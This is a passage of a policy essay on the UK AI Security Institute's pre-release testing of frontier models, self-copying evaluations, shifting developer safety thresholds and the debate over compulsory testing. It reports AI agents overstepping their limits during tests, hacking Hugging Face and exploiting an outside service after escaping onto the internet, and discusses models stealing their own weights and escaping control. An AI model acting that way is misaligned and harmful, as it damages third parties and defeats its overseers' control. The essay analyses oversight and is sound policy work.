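The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave several reasons for the government to do this work itself. Developers were testing their own models to no common standard, and outsiders couldn't verify the results. Some national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The institute could also act as a trusted go-between for companies that share little with each other, partly because of competition law. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, also argued for independent testing: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

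Governments' secret knowledge is a strong reason for them to test models for biological weapons abilities, but a fairly weak one for self-copying, because checking whether a model can rent a server doesn't require a security clearance. The main thing outside researchers lack is early access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it, according to The Star. A body with access to several companies' unreleased models can also run the same tests on all of them, which no developer can do with its rivals' models.

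AISI has its own weaknesses as a tester. Companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models, and it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. If a warning is private, the public can't tell whether anyone acted on it. The government also isn't neutral, because it wants AI investment and growth as well as safety. In one speech, Kyle both warned of catastrophe and promised "a new era of prosperity".

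### Harm before release

Testing before release prevents harm only if the harm would start after release. In the summer of 2026, agents acted against real targets during tests at AISI, which found no resulting harm, and at OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes a third case, which Meta disclosed on 6 August, in which a Meta model got onto the internet and exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after the security firm Irregular misconfigured a test. More tests run in the same way would create more chances for such incidents.

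It makes sense to test whether a model can steal its own weights before its developer gives it work on internal systems, which may be well before release. To copy itself, an agent has to take its weights from wherever they are stored, and before release that is normally the developer's own systems. Companies already have agents working there. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, carry out experiments and fix research infrastructure.

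In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The government doesn't seem to have a specific answer. The closest is Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), for developers to be "quick to report incidents". Prompt reports would help other laboratories avoid the same mistake, but they would come after the harm had occurred.

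### What follows from a bad result

An early warning is useful only if someone has to act on it, and AISI can't block a model's release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said from the start that the institute would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and Kyle assured his Munich audience that its testing was "not a barrier to market access". Developers make those decisions, so their own rules matter a great deal.

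Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable, shows how much a company's rules can change. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of self-copying, measured by success at about half of a set of autonomy tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities more generally. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. The ability to automate AI research became a trigger for stronger safeguards instead.

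There is a reasonable case for changing the threshold, because a model that passes half of some laboratory tasks may be far from able to survive on the open internet. But the same score would have had different consequences in 2023 and in late 2024, and no government had any say in the change. A threshold that a company can move when models get near it is a weak basis for a warning system, even if the company has good reasons for moving it.

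The government replies that developers do act on what AISI finds. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release about the Trends Report, AI minister Kanishka Narayan describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before a system is widely used. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports.

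A developer can patch a filter that lets through a recipe for anthrax, but it is harder to remove the skills needed for self-copying, which are mostly ordinary computing skills that customers want. The useful responses are to guard the weights, monitor agents and make it harder for an escaped copy to find hardware to run on. Some of this is beyond any AI developer's control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware. It also summarises a 2025 report that the government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, which recommended agreed criteria for detecting loss of control and standard procedures for escalating suspected cases. With measures like these in place, somebody would at least act when scores on tests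 of these abilities rose.

### Measurement that lags behind the models

On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. They saw evidence that this was speeding up development, and warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). In its primer, the institute says faster progress could outrun people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that the pace is uncertain and that progress could also slow down.

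This is a serious problem for an argument that depends on trends. In the example above, models were expected to reach 90% the following July, and a nine-month project that started in October would finish just in time for that. If the rate of progress doubles after the July test, models reach 90% in January and the safeguard arrives six months late, even though the people watching the trend made no mistake.

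AISI's warning therefore supports building some safeguards before any test shows they are needed. The letter gives another reason not to wait. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI told Burnham that today's safety methods have serious limits, and that nobody can yet show they would work on much stronger models.

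So far the government has responded mostly with money and plans for standards. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but it doesn't say how much is for testing. More money will help AISI run more tests, but it will help less with the acceleration the letter describes, because the best evidence of that is inside the companies, which decide how much of it to share.

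### The November statement and the argument over compulsion

Burnham had the letter published on 30 November, the day he told a committee of senior MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
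- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, and the statement doesn't mention self-copying. It supports the case for keeping autonomous systems under control more than the case for tests like RepliBench.

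The statement also left testing voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. According to eWEEK, Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that under this arrangement AISI already had access before release to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee access to the next model, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of a legal right to access and the lack of a power to halt a release.

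Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and in January 2025 the government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. A year later, the House of Lords Library found no such legislation. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told a different committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

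The disagreement became more public on 5 December, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without access to their technology.

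Reynolds has a better argument against trying to slow AI development than against requiring tests. The three companies that already let AISI test their models would lose little if the law required it. The law would matter more for a developer that didn't want to be tested, though such a developer might indeed skip the British market. It would do least about open-weight models from abroad.

International rules would avoid some of these problems, but they depend on governments that may not want them. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the same meeting. The G20 leaders don't meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that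 long, and Business Quarter reports that he has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finish.
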